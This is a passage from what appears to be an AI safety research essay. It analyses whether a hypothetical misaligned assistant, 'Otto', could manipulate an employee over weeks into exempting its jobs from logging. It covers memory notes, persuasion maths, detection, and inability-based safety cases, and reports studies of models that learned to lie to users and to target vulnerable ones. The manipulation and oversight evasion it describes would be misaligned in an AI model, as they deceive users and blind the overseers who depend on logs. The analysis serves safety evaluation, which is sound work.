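The evidence is mixed. In one study the survey covers, agents worked on well-defined data tasks. Those that wrote a complete plan at the start and revised it only when necessary did as well as those that thought afresh at every step, and they used between a third and half as many tokens. Manipulating Ines is not as well defined as those tasks, but the result suggests that a model can sometimes make a lot of progress with a plan it made on the first day.

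Otto could produce a generic plan with almost no effort, because its training data contain many novels, sales manuals and accounts of fraud, and tactics such as starting with a small request are widely known. Models also write standing policies for themselves without being asked. In Vending-Bench, for example, Grok 4.7 noted that it would keep quiet about duplicate shipments.

Otto lacks practice. A scam playbook comes from thousands of attempts, and senior staff keep refining it as they see what works. Otto has only Ines to practise on. Its first draft might still be good enough, since she is busy and already trusts Otto. But a model's success with a tested playbook is weak evidence that a plan it has just made up would work.

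Researchers could measure the difference directly by repeating the week-long experiment with three groups. In the first, the AI would follow an agenda written by people. In the second, it would write and revise its own, and in the third, it would have no agenda. If the AI got the harmless app installed as often with its own agenda as with the human one, premise 4 would lose most of its support.

### Plans in storage that other people control

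A plan that Otto makes in week one has to be kept outside the model, in practice in a file or database that belongs to the company.

Such files are often easy to read. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied two personal agents, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, which write notes about their users and reread them in later conversations. OpenClaw keeps its memory as ordinary text files. Anyone at Ines's company with access to a file like that could open it, find a line about making the exemption permanent in week six, and ask why it was there. They could also delete the line, and Otto would start the next morning without the plan or any memory of it.

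A reviewer could still read the plan without recognising it. A note to raise logging with Ines again in week five would look like ordinary diligence, and an honest assistant might write the same thing. A reviewer would do better to compare many notes over time than to look for a single incriminating one. The vaguer Otto's notes are, the more each new run has to infer about their purpose, and the more likely it is that some run will get it wrong.

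Asking the agent to clean up its own memory is not a reliable defence. Mao and colleagues had users ask an agent running on MiniMax-M3 to correct or delete a note. After two such requests, about three quarters of the notes remained, though the agent relied on them somewhat less often. The requests worked better than taking the statement back in conversation, but an administrator who wants a note gone should delete it personally, especially if the agent has its own reasons for keeping it.

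The company could also switch the memory off or wipe it every week, but this would make the AI less useful. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 20 models carry out a series of tasks in 18 simulated workplaces, from cinema bookings to closing factory orders, with a fresh conversation for every task. Google's Gemini 4 Argon averaged 26 points out of 100 when the researchers erased its notes between tasks and 81 when it could keep them. GPT-6 Astra averaged 26 and 78. Few companies would accept this loss to guard against a campaign they have no reason to suspect.

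### How well notes preserve the facts

Memory systems now recall single facts well. The LoCoMo benchmark has 1,540 questions about long, multi-session conversations. In *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a system in which the agent sorts what it learns into linked documents and also keeps the original messages. The system answered 89% of the questions correctly with GPT-6 Luna and 93% with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

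On BEAM-100K, which tests ten different memory skills, the same system with GPT-6 Luna scored only 54 out of 100. It scored 37 for handling contradictory statements and 24 for recognising that its memory didn't contain the answer. That last weakness could expose a manipulator. If Ines asked Otto what it had said about backups, and they had never discussed them, Otto might invent a conversation that she knew never happened.

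The originals turned out to matter more than the summaries. When Fu and colleagues cut off access to one or the other, accuracy on LoCoMo fell further without the original messages. Summaries help an agent find the right place, but they leave out details that a later question may need. The loss can grow when each new summary is based on the previous one. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) calls this semantic drift and gives the example of a preference that changes in strength as a system summarises it again and again. Ines's consent to a two-week exemption for test jobs could shrink to "Ines agreed to the exemption", and Otto would then remind her of something she never said. (Ding and colleagues found that compaction barely changed a model's manner, but a steady manner is no protection against a wrong fact.)

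Otto could avoid much of this by rereading everything. With a single target, ten 50-word messages a day for 42 days come to 21,000 words. That fits easily into a modern context window, so storage space is not the problem.

LoCoMo also makes memory look better than it is. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, calculated that 94% of its questions depend on no more than two earlier sessions. They built a harder benchmark, Memora, in which simulated users talk to an assistant for a week, a month or a quarter and keep changing their preferences, plans and budgets. It penalises answers that rely on outdated facts:

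score = max(0, P − λ(1 − F))

P is the share of the required current facts that the answer includes, F is the share of the outdated facts that it correctly leaves out, and λ is the share of all checked facts that are outdated. Suppose Ines has shortened the exemption, and an answer to a question about it is checked against three current facts and one outdated fact, the old end date. An answer that includes all four has P = 1, F = 0 and λ = 0.25, so it scores 0.75. If a manipulator's next request depended on the end date, including the old one could be a far more serious error than the loss of 0.25 reflects.

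Scores generally fell as the history grew. On recall of stored facts, the memory system A-Mem dropped from 72 points after a week to 41 after a quarter, and MemoBase dropped from 44 to 15. On questions that required combining several facts, the best system scored 30 after a week and 11 after a quarter. In a sample of 25 bad recommendations, Uddin and colleagues traced 16 to a preference the user had since changed.

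These figures are less bad for Otto than they look. All the memory systems relied on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the simulated users had an average of 155 conversations in a week and 1,991 in a quarter. Ines's whole campaign has 42 contacts, so its volume is lower than in Memora's shortest setting.

The newest models still have trouble updating their notes when something changes. Partway through each series of tasks, Huang and colleagues made a change without telling the agent, such as moving a directory or rewriting a rule. After the first task that the change affected, no model had correctly recorded more than 38% of the new information. In cases where the old notes had been right, the share of replacements that were correct rose from 21% after the first affected task to 65% after the fourth. Part of the delay was unavoidable, because some of the new information came to light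 only in later tasks. The agents kept about 90% of the notes that were still valid, so they were better at preserving information than at noticing that it had changed.

Silent changes would also affect a campaign. If the review team decided that every exemption needed its approval, the plan in Otto's file would be out of date, and Otto might learn this only from Ines's reactions.

In *The Horizon Gap*'s terms, memory that lasts across sessions fails when it goes stale or when old material interferes with new. Benchmarks have begun to test for this. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests whether memory can turn an agent into an experienced colleague. Its 451 questions cover matters such as how a workplace's software behaves, which routines it uses and what tends to go wrong. This is close to the knowledge Otto would need to manage an exemption, except that it doesn't cover the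 people involved.

### Notes that change the model's views

Stored text can also change what a model says and does, which researchers call belief drift. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after a period of debate or reading. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 changed its answers to 55% of the questions about moral dilemmas and safety, and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 25% of its answers. In tasks where the choice of a tool implied a view, both models changed their choice about 40% of the time.

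A model can change its position just from reading, without anyone arguing with it. Grok 4 changed its position on 27% of political questions after reading long political texts, and GPT-5 on 13.5%. The models tended to move towards the politics of the texts. These shifts largely remained when Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences most closely related to each question, so the general slant of a text seems to matter more than its particular arguments.

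If the scaffold loaded weeks of pro-logging messages every morning, Otto might come to agree with them and give up the campaign. In AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), Geng argues that memory amplifies such drift. That is plausible, but the experiments measured views straight after the debate or the reading. They don't show whether a shift would last overnight if only a summary were carried over. They also concern opinions that the models stated openly, on questions where models from different companies often disagree. A goal that training has built into Otto may be much harder to change.

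Mao and colleagues tested what survives from one conversation to the next. In 1,600 tasks, a user made a doubtful claim in one conversation and asked related questions in another, and the agent could carry the claim over only by writing it down. Agents relied on the claim in 68% of cases when they had saved it and in 36% when they had not. Newer models such as GPT-6 Sol did much better overall, but the newest generation still relied on the claim in 41% of cases when they had saved it and in 17% when they had not. In 39% of all runs, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it, and in 25% the note no longer recorded who had made the claim.

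Suppose Ines remarks that companies end up in court because of unlogged jobs. Otto might save this as "company policy is to log every job", and in the next morning's run he would read it as a rule. But the agents in this study were ordinary, obliging assistants, and a model with a hidden goal might be less likely to accept such a note.

Notes can also affect decisions they aren't relevant to. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored facts about a user's personality, such as impatience or a dislike of spending money, then gave agents tasks where those traits should have made no difference. All eight models chose worse settings for their tools, at rates of 38% to 83%, compared with 5% to 12% when the stored facts were neutral. Neither warnings in the prompt nor relevance filters fully solved the problem. A note that Ines hates waiting for her jobs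 could lead Otto to rush a request it should have held back.

Otto would place the same undue trust in its own notes. If it wrote in week one that Ines was open to less logging, when all she had said was "good to know", later runs might treat her openness as settled and continue with the plan. This would keep the plan consistent from day to day, but Otto would be slow to notice that she had never agreed.

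## Whether a stable disposition can replace a plan

Otto's notes can go stale, but Ines has her own memory. If Monday's conversation leaves her slightly less keen on logging, she may still feel that way at work on Tuesday, whether or not Otto has a record of the change. The second reply to the argument from incoherence relies on this. A disposition is a trained tendency that a model shows in every conversation without planning or remembering it. A model that influences a person in the same direction every day might change them a lot over six weeks, because the person retains the effect between conversations.

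Suppose training has left Otto with no scheme and no notes about Ines, only a bias against logging. Whenever logging comes up, Otto mentions what the logs cost but not what they catch. It does this on the fortieth day as on the first, because the bias is part of the default character it drifts back to. According to Premise 2, a campaign needs a stable strategy and a record of facts, but this version of Otto has neither, so it can't lose them.

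### How small shifts add up

Suppose each contact moves Ines's opinion by s points, and a share r of the total shift survives until the next contact. After two contacts the shift is s + rs, after three it is s + rs + r²s, and after n contacts it is

shift = s(1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

With s = 2 points on a 100-point scale and 30 contacts, the total is about 19 points if r = 0.9 and 4 if r = 0.5. However long the contacts continue, the total can't exceed s/(1 − r), which is 20 points for r = 0.9 and 4 for r = 0.5. Ines comes within about 3% of that limit after five contacts if r = 0.5 and after 33 if r = 0.9.

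The value of r depends on the person and on the time between contacts. An opinion fades more over a month than overnight, so the same lean accumulates more in daily conversations than in rare ones.

### How long a shift lasts

Three follow-up measurements give a rough idea of r. Hackenburg and colleagues took two of them after political conversations, one a month later and the other, in the contest with human experts, about ten months later. The third comes from a side experiment that Velez and colleagues ran before their eight-week test. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot the participants had been using for a few weeks. The chatbot presented social media favourably to some participants and gave others a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later.

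If opinions fade at a constant rate, a share R left after d days implies a daily r of R^(1/d).

| Conversations | Time until follow-up | Share of effect left | Implied r per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, familiar chatbot | 3 weeks | 60% | 0.98 |
| British politics, GPT-4o | 1 month | 36–42% | 0.97 |
| British politics, several models | About 10 months | 14% | 0.99 |

The slower rate over ten months suggests that shifts in opinion fade quickly at first and more slowly later. But these studies didn't measure anyone the next morning, when Ines would next talk to Otto. Even if 60% of each shift vanished by morning, 30 contacts worth 2 points each would still add up to about 25 points, provided the rest lasted the month.

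Evidence on moral judgements and behaviour is mixed. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an effect that was, if anything, larger after two weeks, but the experiment had only about 50 people, and the later result was barely significant after two outliers were removed. In the donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues detected no effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months after the AI had raised giving to Save the Children. In a healthcare experiment, *Directional AI Advice* (2026) found an effect on patients' diagnostic testing three to six months after their access to a chatbot had ended, but some of those patients may have kept consulting other AI tools, which would have renewed the effect.

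Forgetting therefore doesn't look like the main obstacle. With r = 0.97, 42 daily contacts worth 2 points each would move Ines by 48 points, enough to turn a firm supporter of logging into an opponent. None of the experiments here found a shift like that. The doubtful part of the calculation is s, because the formula assumes that the fortieth conversation is as persuasive as the first. In the contest with human experts, persuasiveness closely tracked the number of checkable claims, and the AI made about 37 of them per conversation. It probably couldn't find 37 claims to make against a log file even once, and it would need new ones every day.

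Suppose instead that each contact has only a share q of the force of the one before. The total is then

shift = s(r^n − q^n) / (r − q)

With s = 2, r = 0.97 and q = 0.8, the shift peaks at 7.4 points after ten contacts, then falls to 3.3 by day 42 because Ines forgets more between contacts than Otto adds. The value of q is invented, and it matters more than anything in the table. Nobody can say whether six weeks of a repeated lean adds up to 3 points or 48 until someone measures how much its effect shrinks with each repetition.

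### Eight weeks of the same lean

In the stealth experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot had the same instruction every day, and its remarks about universal basic income didn't build on one another. This makes the experiment a fairly good test of a disposition, though a poor test of a plan. The chatbot's effect was tiny, and weekly surveys found no clear growth in it.

The formula would have predicted very little growth, though, because people rarely encountered the lean. When the chatbot argued for a basic income, people had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned it in eight weeks, and when it argued against one, they had 1.8. Even at one mention every three weeks, a daily r of 0.97 compounds to about 0.53 between mentions, so the total effect can never be much more than twice that of a single mention.

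People with more openings for the topic were no more persuaded, but this is only weak evidence against accumulation. The third of people with the most openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78. If the effects had simply added up, the gap in persuasion between these groups would have been about 0.03 standard deviations, too small for the experiment to detect.

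A later analysis by the same researchers is harder to reconcile with the reply. Among people who had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations. Among those who had one within a week, it was 0.059, not far above the 0.034 for everybody. The effect of a passing mention may fade within days, much faster than that of a full conversation. Velez and colleagues caution against a causal reading, since people's choice of what to talk about determined which group they were in. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the openly persuasive chat.

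So a bias that appears once or twice a month has almost no effect. Otto's would appear much more often, because each of its jobs leaves a log. The experiment can't show what effect a bias would have at that frequency.

### How training could produce a lean

A developer wouldn't have to intend any of this. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one set of conversations, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see. Admitting the error earned bad ratings, so the model learned to claim the booking had gone through. In another set, users wanted encouragement for habits such as drug use, and the model learned to give it.

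The models learned to manipulate without learning to plan. No conversation in the main experiments had more than two turns, and when Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, the training became unstable and the behaviour got no worse.

The models also learned whom to manipulate. In the version where only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model identified those users from cues in the conversation and behaved properly with the rest. A stable disposition can therefore produce different behavior with different people. If Ines's way of writing is enough of a cue, Otto could give her a slanted account of logging and be candid about it with the review team, without remembering either of them.

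That makes such a disposition hard to detect. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them. The manipulative models often scored about the same as before training. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some cases. In the booking case, filtering stopped the lies, but the model began suggesting that the user might not want to travel.

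These were small models from 2024, and the simulated users were easy to please. Later work with people supports the basic worry that users reward behaviour that isn't good for them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) gave people a choice of response styles. A majority preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better.

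*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found something similar for models that seek a relationship with the user, for instance by joking, expressing feelings or confiding in them. On a 100-point scale, people found such models 11 points more engaging than cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. A developer who trains on ratings of single conversations would see only the 11-point advantage. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had risen by nearly a point a year on a ten-point scale.

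Ratings of this sort would make a model warm and agreeable, but they would not by themselves make it dislike logging. Otto would develop that dislike only if something in its training also rewarded unlogged work.

### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a lean could achieve in one conversation. Its dataset, PUPPET, covers 1,035 people in the United States and Britain who each picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. In some conversations the model had a hidden incentive that went against the user's interests, such as selling something or making the user more dependent on it. In others the hidden incentive was benign, or there was none. People rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

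The ratings moved by about 16 points on average, but that figure is a poor estimate of s because it counts movement in either direction and includes the conversations without a hidden incentive. The median change was close to zero, and anyone who rates a vague statement twice in half an hour may give two different numbers. The average push towards the hidden goal can't have been more than 16 points and was presumably much less. People gave the second rating straight after the conversation, so the data can't be used to estimate r. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, a follow-up, describes the changes as short term.

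Shen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that is more useful for judging a disposition. Agents with only a hidden objective steered people towards harmful financial and emotional choices nearly as well as agents that also had explicit psychological strategies. If that holds generally, a goal built into Otto by training would be enough, and Otto would work out its methods afresh in each conversation.

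Shen and colleagues also tested four published methods for detecting manipulation. Of the nine scores these methods produced, only a general rating of persuasiveness rose with the size of the change in belief, with a correlation of just 0.14. A company that scanned Otto's messages for guilt trips and false urgency might flag many that had no effect on Ines and miss the ones that did. Language models did better when asked to predict the change directly, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5, but their predictions were typically off by 14 to 17 points, about as much as the average change.

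### Weeks with the same chatbot

The main trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closest to isolating a disposition. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked with a version of Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers set the model's warmth with a steering vector, a fixed adjustment to its activations in every conversation, so a warm model stayed warm throughout the trial without an agenda. Some participants had a model that could draw on their earlier chats, and the rest had one that started afresh each time.

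Compared with the cold models, the warm ones made people feel about 10 points more understood and 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended. They raised reliance, which includes acting on the model's advice, by less than 3 points. Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the warmest model put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was a little over halfway from neutral to that peak.

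Memory made little difference to most of these outcomes, although participants could easily tell whether the model had it. Even without memory, warm models seemed more personalised than cold ones. This is good evidence for the part of the reply that says a person can grow attached over weeks to a model that remembers nothing about them.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion in a shorter trial. Over five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships. The chatbot had either no memory, summaries of earlier sessions, or a profile drawn from a survey. Repeated exposure changed how close, competent and useful the AI seemed more than personalisation did. Every group had all five sessions, so some of the change may have come from participants getting used to the study.

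Only some effects in Kirk and colleagues' trial accumulated in the way the formula describes. Warmth moved people about 14 points towards seeing the model as a friend instead of a tool, but that view formed within the first week and then didn't change. Reliance grew more steadily. People who discussed personal problems relied on the model more than people who discussed politics did, by 7 points in the first week and 10 in the fourth.

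The belief that AI systems are conscious came closest to building up over time. After a month of conversations, people who had talked with warm models held it about 5 points more strongly than people who had talked with cold ones. A separate group had only one conversation each and showed no detectable difference a month later. Kirk and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to the month-long and single-conversation groups, so the comparison isn't perfect, but the result is what one would expect if small shifts added up.

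Some people become strongly attached to a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) notes that people who depend emotionally on the companion chatbot Replika often see it as having needs and feelings they must attend to. Kirk and colleagues mention reports of users in distress after an outage or an update changed their companion. In their own trial, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. A person who feels that way about a particular model might resist its replacement. That resistance would benefit a misaligned model even if the model had done nothing to cause it.

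Ibrahim and colleagues found that over three weeks, users became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from a sycophantic AI as from close friends and family, and less satisfied with their real-world social contact. This may be the most relevant finding for Ines, who is partly protected because she can ask a colleague whether an exemption sounds sensible. If she gets used to asking Otto instead, that protection weakens, even though Otto never aimed to weaken it. However, the study was about personal advice, and people may be slower to stop consulting colleagues about their work.

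### A general shift and a specific act

A disposition can plausibly produce trust, dependence and a drift in opinion. In the original case, though, the harm was one act, and a change of opinion isn't enough to bring it about. Somebody also has to draft the change request and send it when Ines is ready to agree.

Even a real shift in opinion may barely change what people decide. Velez and colleagues used their results to estimate the effect on a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion would have changed the vote by about 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that included zero, compared with 21 points for one open conversation.

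But some of the order and timing can come from the surroundings. Suppose that whenever Otto sets up a batch of work, it suggests turning off logging for the least important tenth of the jobs that still have it. If Ines agrees to 21 of 42 suggestions, only about 11% of the jobs are still logged at the end. Otto needs no memory of earlier runs, because the current settings show how much logging has already been turned off. Ines determines the timing by agreeing on the days when she is willing.

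This works because every step is the same and has the same aim. It would fail if the steps had to differ, as they do in the original case. A disposition also provides no way to meet a deadline. If the unlogged jobs mattered only on the night of a particular software release, Otto would have to get Ines's agreement before then.

Asking all the time risks detection. A model that raises logging at every opportunity gives Ines 42 chances to notice, while a planner can stay quiet about it for two weeks. Participants in the stealth experiment noticed even the rare mentions, though only slightly.

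A disposition can work without a plan when it doesn't matter who acts. A widely used model talks with thousands of people in Ines's position. If a lean in its answers doubled the share who would approve an exemption, from 1% to 2%, it would double the number of approvals without targeting anyone in particular. A disposition can also cause harm through a general shift in attitudes. If everyone at a company gradually comes to see safety checks as a nuisance, nobody has to be persuaded by a certain day. A disposition is probably better suited to causing that kind of shift than a campaign, which has to work on people one at a time.

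### Trust built over weeks and used once

The two routes can also be combined. Suppose Otto spends five weeks being friendly and useful, as its developers intended, with no plan and no notes. In week six, Ines mentions that she is rewriting the logging rules. Otto's hidden goal now gives it a reason to argue for exempting its own jobs, and it makes the best case it can. That takes coherence within a single conversation, which current models have. A reviewer would find nothing wrong in the earlier weeks, because the help was honest. Those weeks don't count as part of a campaign, since they served no hidden goal.

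Each half of this has some support. In trials by Kirk and colleagues and by Ibrahim and colleagues, attachment and advice-seeking built up over weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that one conversation can lead people to act immediately, since participants gave money to charity before the effect had time to fade. The week-long friendship experiment combined trust with a request, but humans had written the agenda that led up to the request.

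It is less clear that the weeks of trust add much. In the stealth experiment, people who had trusted the platform beforehand shifted by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021, a difference that could easily be chance. Strangers are also quite easy to persuade. When Velez and colleagues tested their two models on people recruited online, one conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with the other. People who had used the researchers' platform for twelve weeks moved by only 0.36 in their open conversation. This suggests that Otto might argue as well on its first day as in its sixth week, but it doesn't show that familiarity reduces persuasion, because the samples differed and the twelve-week users talked to a separate chatbot in the survey.

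Trust could matter more for whether Ines checks. On the first day she would read a change request from Otto line by line, but by week six she may only glance at one. These trials didn't report how carefully people check the work of an assistant they have come to like. Researchers could test this by adding one step to a trial like Kirk and colleagues'. At the end of the month, either the familiar model or an unfamiliar one would ask each participant to skip a check that protects their own payment. If the familiar model succeeded much more often, weeks of ordinary helpfulness would be having the effect that premise 2 attributes to a plan.

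A second signature from the review team would still help, but if that team uses Otto too, the signer has also had six weeks to get used to trusting it.

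## How reliable a campaign must be, and how long the inability claim lasts

A developer who accepts that Otto can follow a plan for six weeks can still argue that Otto would make a mistake at some point. The protection this gives depends partly on how likely a mistake is and partly on how many people Otto could try the plan on.

### Thirty contacts in a row

Six weeks contain 30 working days. Suppose Otto has one contact with Ines on each of them, every contact has to go well, and one bad contact doesn't make another more likely. If each contact goes well with probability p, the campaign succeeds with probability p^30, which is 55% when p is 98% and 21% when p is 95%.

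The second figure is less reassuring if Otto can correct itself. If it repairs 80% of its slips, only one contact in a hundred does lasting damage, and the chance of getting through 30 contacts without any is 0.99^30, or about 74%.

Whether Otto could repair that many slips depends on what kind they are. In the week-long friendship experiment, people forgave an AI that forgot their names, but Otto can hardly take back a message asking Ines to abolish logging. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared failed attempts by different models and found that newer models were much better at adapting to a mistake instead of repeating it. They still struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to seek out information, and dealing with Ines involves both.

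Probably only a few of the 30 contacts need to go well. The original case has about six steps that matter, one a week, and Otto does its ordinary job on the other days. If each of those six contacts has a 95% chance of going well, the chance that all six do is also 74%, without any repairs.

The contacts aren't independent either. Suppose every message works on 19 people in 20 and none works on the twentieth. The average contact is still 95% reliable, but 95% of campaigns succeed. The same average reliability can therefore give a campaign success rate anywhere from 21% to 95%, depending on how much the failures cluster in the same people.

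### A half-life for campaigns

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a similar calculation for tasks of any length. It assumes that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of work, measured in human time. Then

success = 2^(−t/T)

where t is the length of the task and T is the agent's half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has a one-in-four chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

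If each contact with Ines takes 20 minutes of work, 98% reliability per contact corresponds to a half-life of about eleven and a half hours. The 30 contacts take ten hours, so the chance of success is again 55%.

Ord's explanation was that a long task is a series of smaller ones, and that failing any of them fails the whole task. That would mean agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better. In METR's data, about half of them succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half, and more than a fifth succeeded at tasks of 12 hours. If their risk of failure had stayed constant over time, fewer than one in a hundred would have succeeded at the 12-hour tasks. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes, but also that combining results from people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

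Under the half-life model, the 80% horizon should be log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Across models, though, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. In METR's 2026 figures, the ratio ranges from about 0.1 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.26 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All of these ratios are below 0.32, whereas noise alone would put some above it.

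By February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, had given up the constant risk. The analyst Gus Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, which adds one number, k, to the formula:

success = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

With k = 1, this is the half-life model. Hamilton found k significantly below 1 for every model and typically around 0.6, which would put the ratio at 0.15. When k is below 1, agents are less likely to succeed on short tasks than the half-life model predicts, and more likely to succeed on long ones.

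An inability argument depends heavily on the choice of curve. The table applies three curves to the 14 hours of work in the campaign against Ines, treating that work as a software task. The last column uses the limit Dassanayake and colleagues suggest, less than one success in a thousand attempts.

| Curve | Chance for GPT-5 (horizon 2 h 17 min) | Chance for a model with a 40-hour horizon | Horizon needed to stay under 1 in 1,000 |
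|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 1.4% | 78% | Below 84 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 13% | 69% | Below 18 minutes |
| Logistic, β = 0.81 | 19% | 70% | Below 10 seconds |

The curves give roughly the same result for a late-2026 model but very different results for which models would be safe. Under the half-life curve, every model with a time horizon under 84 minutes would have counted as safe, while under the logistic curve that METR uses, almost none would. The data can't establish which curve is right. Ord notes that the logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and that the two differ by a factor of 20 on how short a task must be for 99% success. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. A developer therefore can't base a one-in-a-thousand claim on a time horizon.

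Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the data don't establish that a campaign gets safer for the manipulator as it goes on, though Hamilton's result might suggest it. Suppose half of all targets are wary and half are trusting, and each campaign has a constant weekly risk of failure that is higher with wary targets. By week four, most of the surviving campaigns are against trusting people, so the average risk has fallen even though no single campaign has become safer. When the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for nearly all the models METR has tested, the risk within each task could be falling, constant or rising.

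Zhao also ran four experiments on two open reasoning models, using tasks that a program could check step by step. When the models had to do twice as many steps, their accuracy on the first steps fell, although those steps hadn't changed. The largest part of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt. If something similar holds for conversation, Otto would do better to load one day's instructions at a time than the whole six-week plan.

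### Many targets at once

Otto doesn't have to rely on Ines alone. Dassanayake and colleagues point out that an AI doesn't tire and can work on many employees at once. If n campaigns each succeed independently with probability s, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − s)^n. If s is 5% and there are 100 targets, that chance is 99.4%, even though the same model would fail 19 in 20 tests against a single volunteer.

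The risk of exposure grows in the same way. If each campaign has a 2% chance of ending with someone reporting the AI, 100 campaigns have an 87% chance of producing at least one report.

Suppose each campaign ends in a success (5%), a report (2%) or nothing (93%). The chance that 100 campaigns bring at least one success and no reports is 0.98^100 − 0.93^100, or 13%. That chance peaks at about 44% with 24 targets, so a manipulator who needed a success and no reports would choose fewer than 100. The manipulator could also work on one person at a time and stop after the first success. This gives a 71% chance of succeeding before anyone reports the manipulation, but it would take 14 campaigns on average. At six weeks each, that is more than a year and a half, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model.

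A campaign needs only one success if nobody can undo it. If an employee gives an AI access to its own weights and it copies them to an outside server, a report the next day comes too late. Ines's exemption can be undone, because her company can switch the logging back on as soon as someone notices. Otto would need the exemption to go unnoticed for as long as the unlogged jobs mattered, so a report from any other target could still undo its success with Ines.

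One exposure ends every campaign if the developer connects it to the others. Every copy of Otto runs on the same weights, so good evidence of a hidden goal in one conversation is evidence about every copy. The developer can then withdraw the model everywhere, whereas a gang of human fraudsters can lose a member and carry on. But a report that an assistant keeps suggesting less logging looks like a complaint about a bad suggestion. If only one report in ten led to a proper investigation, the chance of exposure across 100 campaigns would fall from 87% to 18%.

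A company may also have far fewer than 100 suitable targets. If three people can change the logging rules, the chance that at least one campaign succeeds is 14%.

Campaigns by copies of one model are unlikely to be independent, because the copies share blind spots. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's repeated attempts in which a model either always passed or always failed the same task 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. The targets also have things in common. If the company has drilled its staff never to touch the logs, an approach that fails with Ines will probably fail with her colleagues. If outcomes were perfectly correlated, a 5% chance per campaign would mean a 5% chance that all 100 succeed and a 95% chance that none does, so the extra targets wouldn't raise the chance of any success.

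Reports can cluster as well. Two colleagues who compare notes might discover that Otto gave them different reasons for the same request, and report it when neither would have done so alone. Dassanayake and colleagues include in strategic planning the ability to pursue one strategy across separate copies that share no memory. Without this ability, a model's copies would interfere with one another more often as it took on more targets.

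### What an inability argument has to state

The inability arguments that Clymer et al. and later writers describe need a threshold for what counts as incapable, a serious attempt to draw out the ability, and a margin for error. The claim of inability must hold for as long as the model is in use, so it also needs an expiry date.

Dassanayake and colleagues suggest a demanding threshold of 99% confidence that fewer than one attempt in a thousand succeeds. To meet it, a developer needs about 4,600 attempts without a single success. If each attempt is a six-week campaign against a different volunteer, the developer needs nearly 50% more people than Velez and colleagues recruited for their eight-week experiment. The developer would have to repeat this for every task in the test suite.

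Even that might not be enough. As an example of acceptable risk, the same paper gives a one-in-a-million chance per year that a model copies out its own weights. If manipulation worked one time in a thousand, the model would have to try it less than once in a thousand years to stay within that limit. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 10%. The rest of the safety case would have to show that safeguards stop most attempts or that the model almost never makes one.

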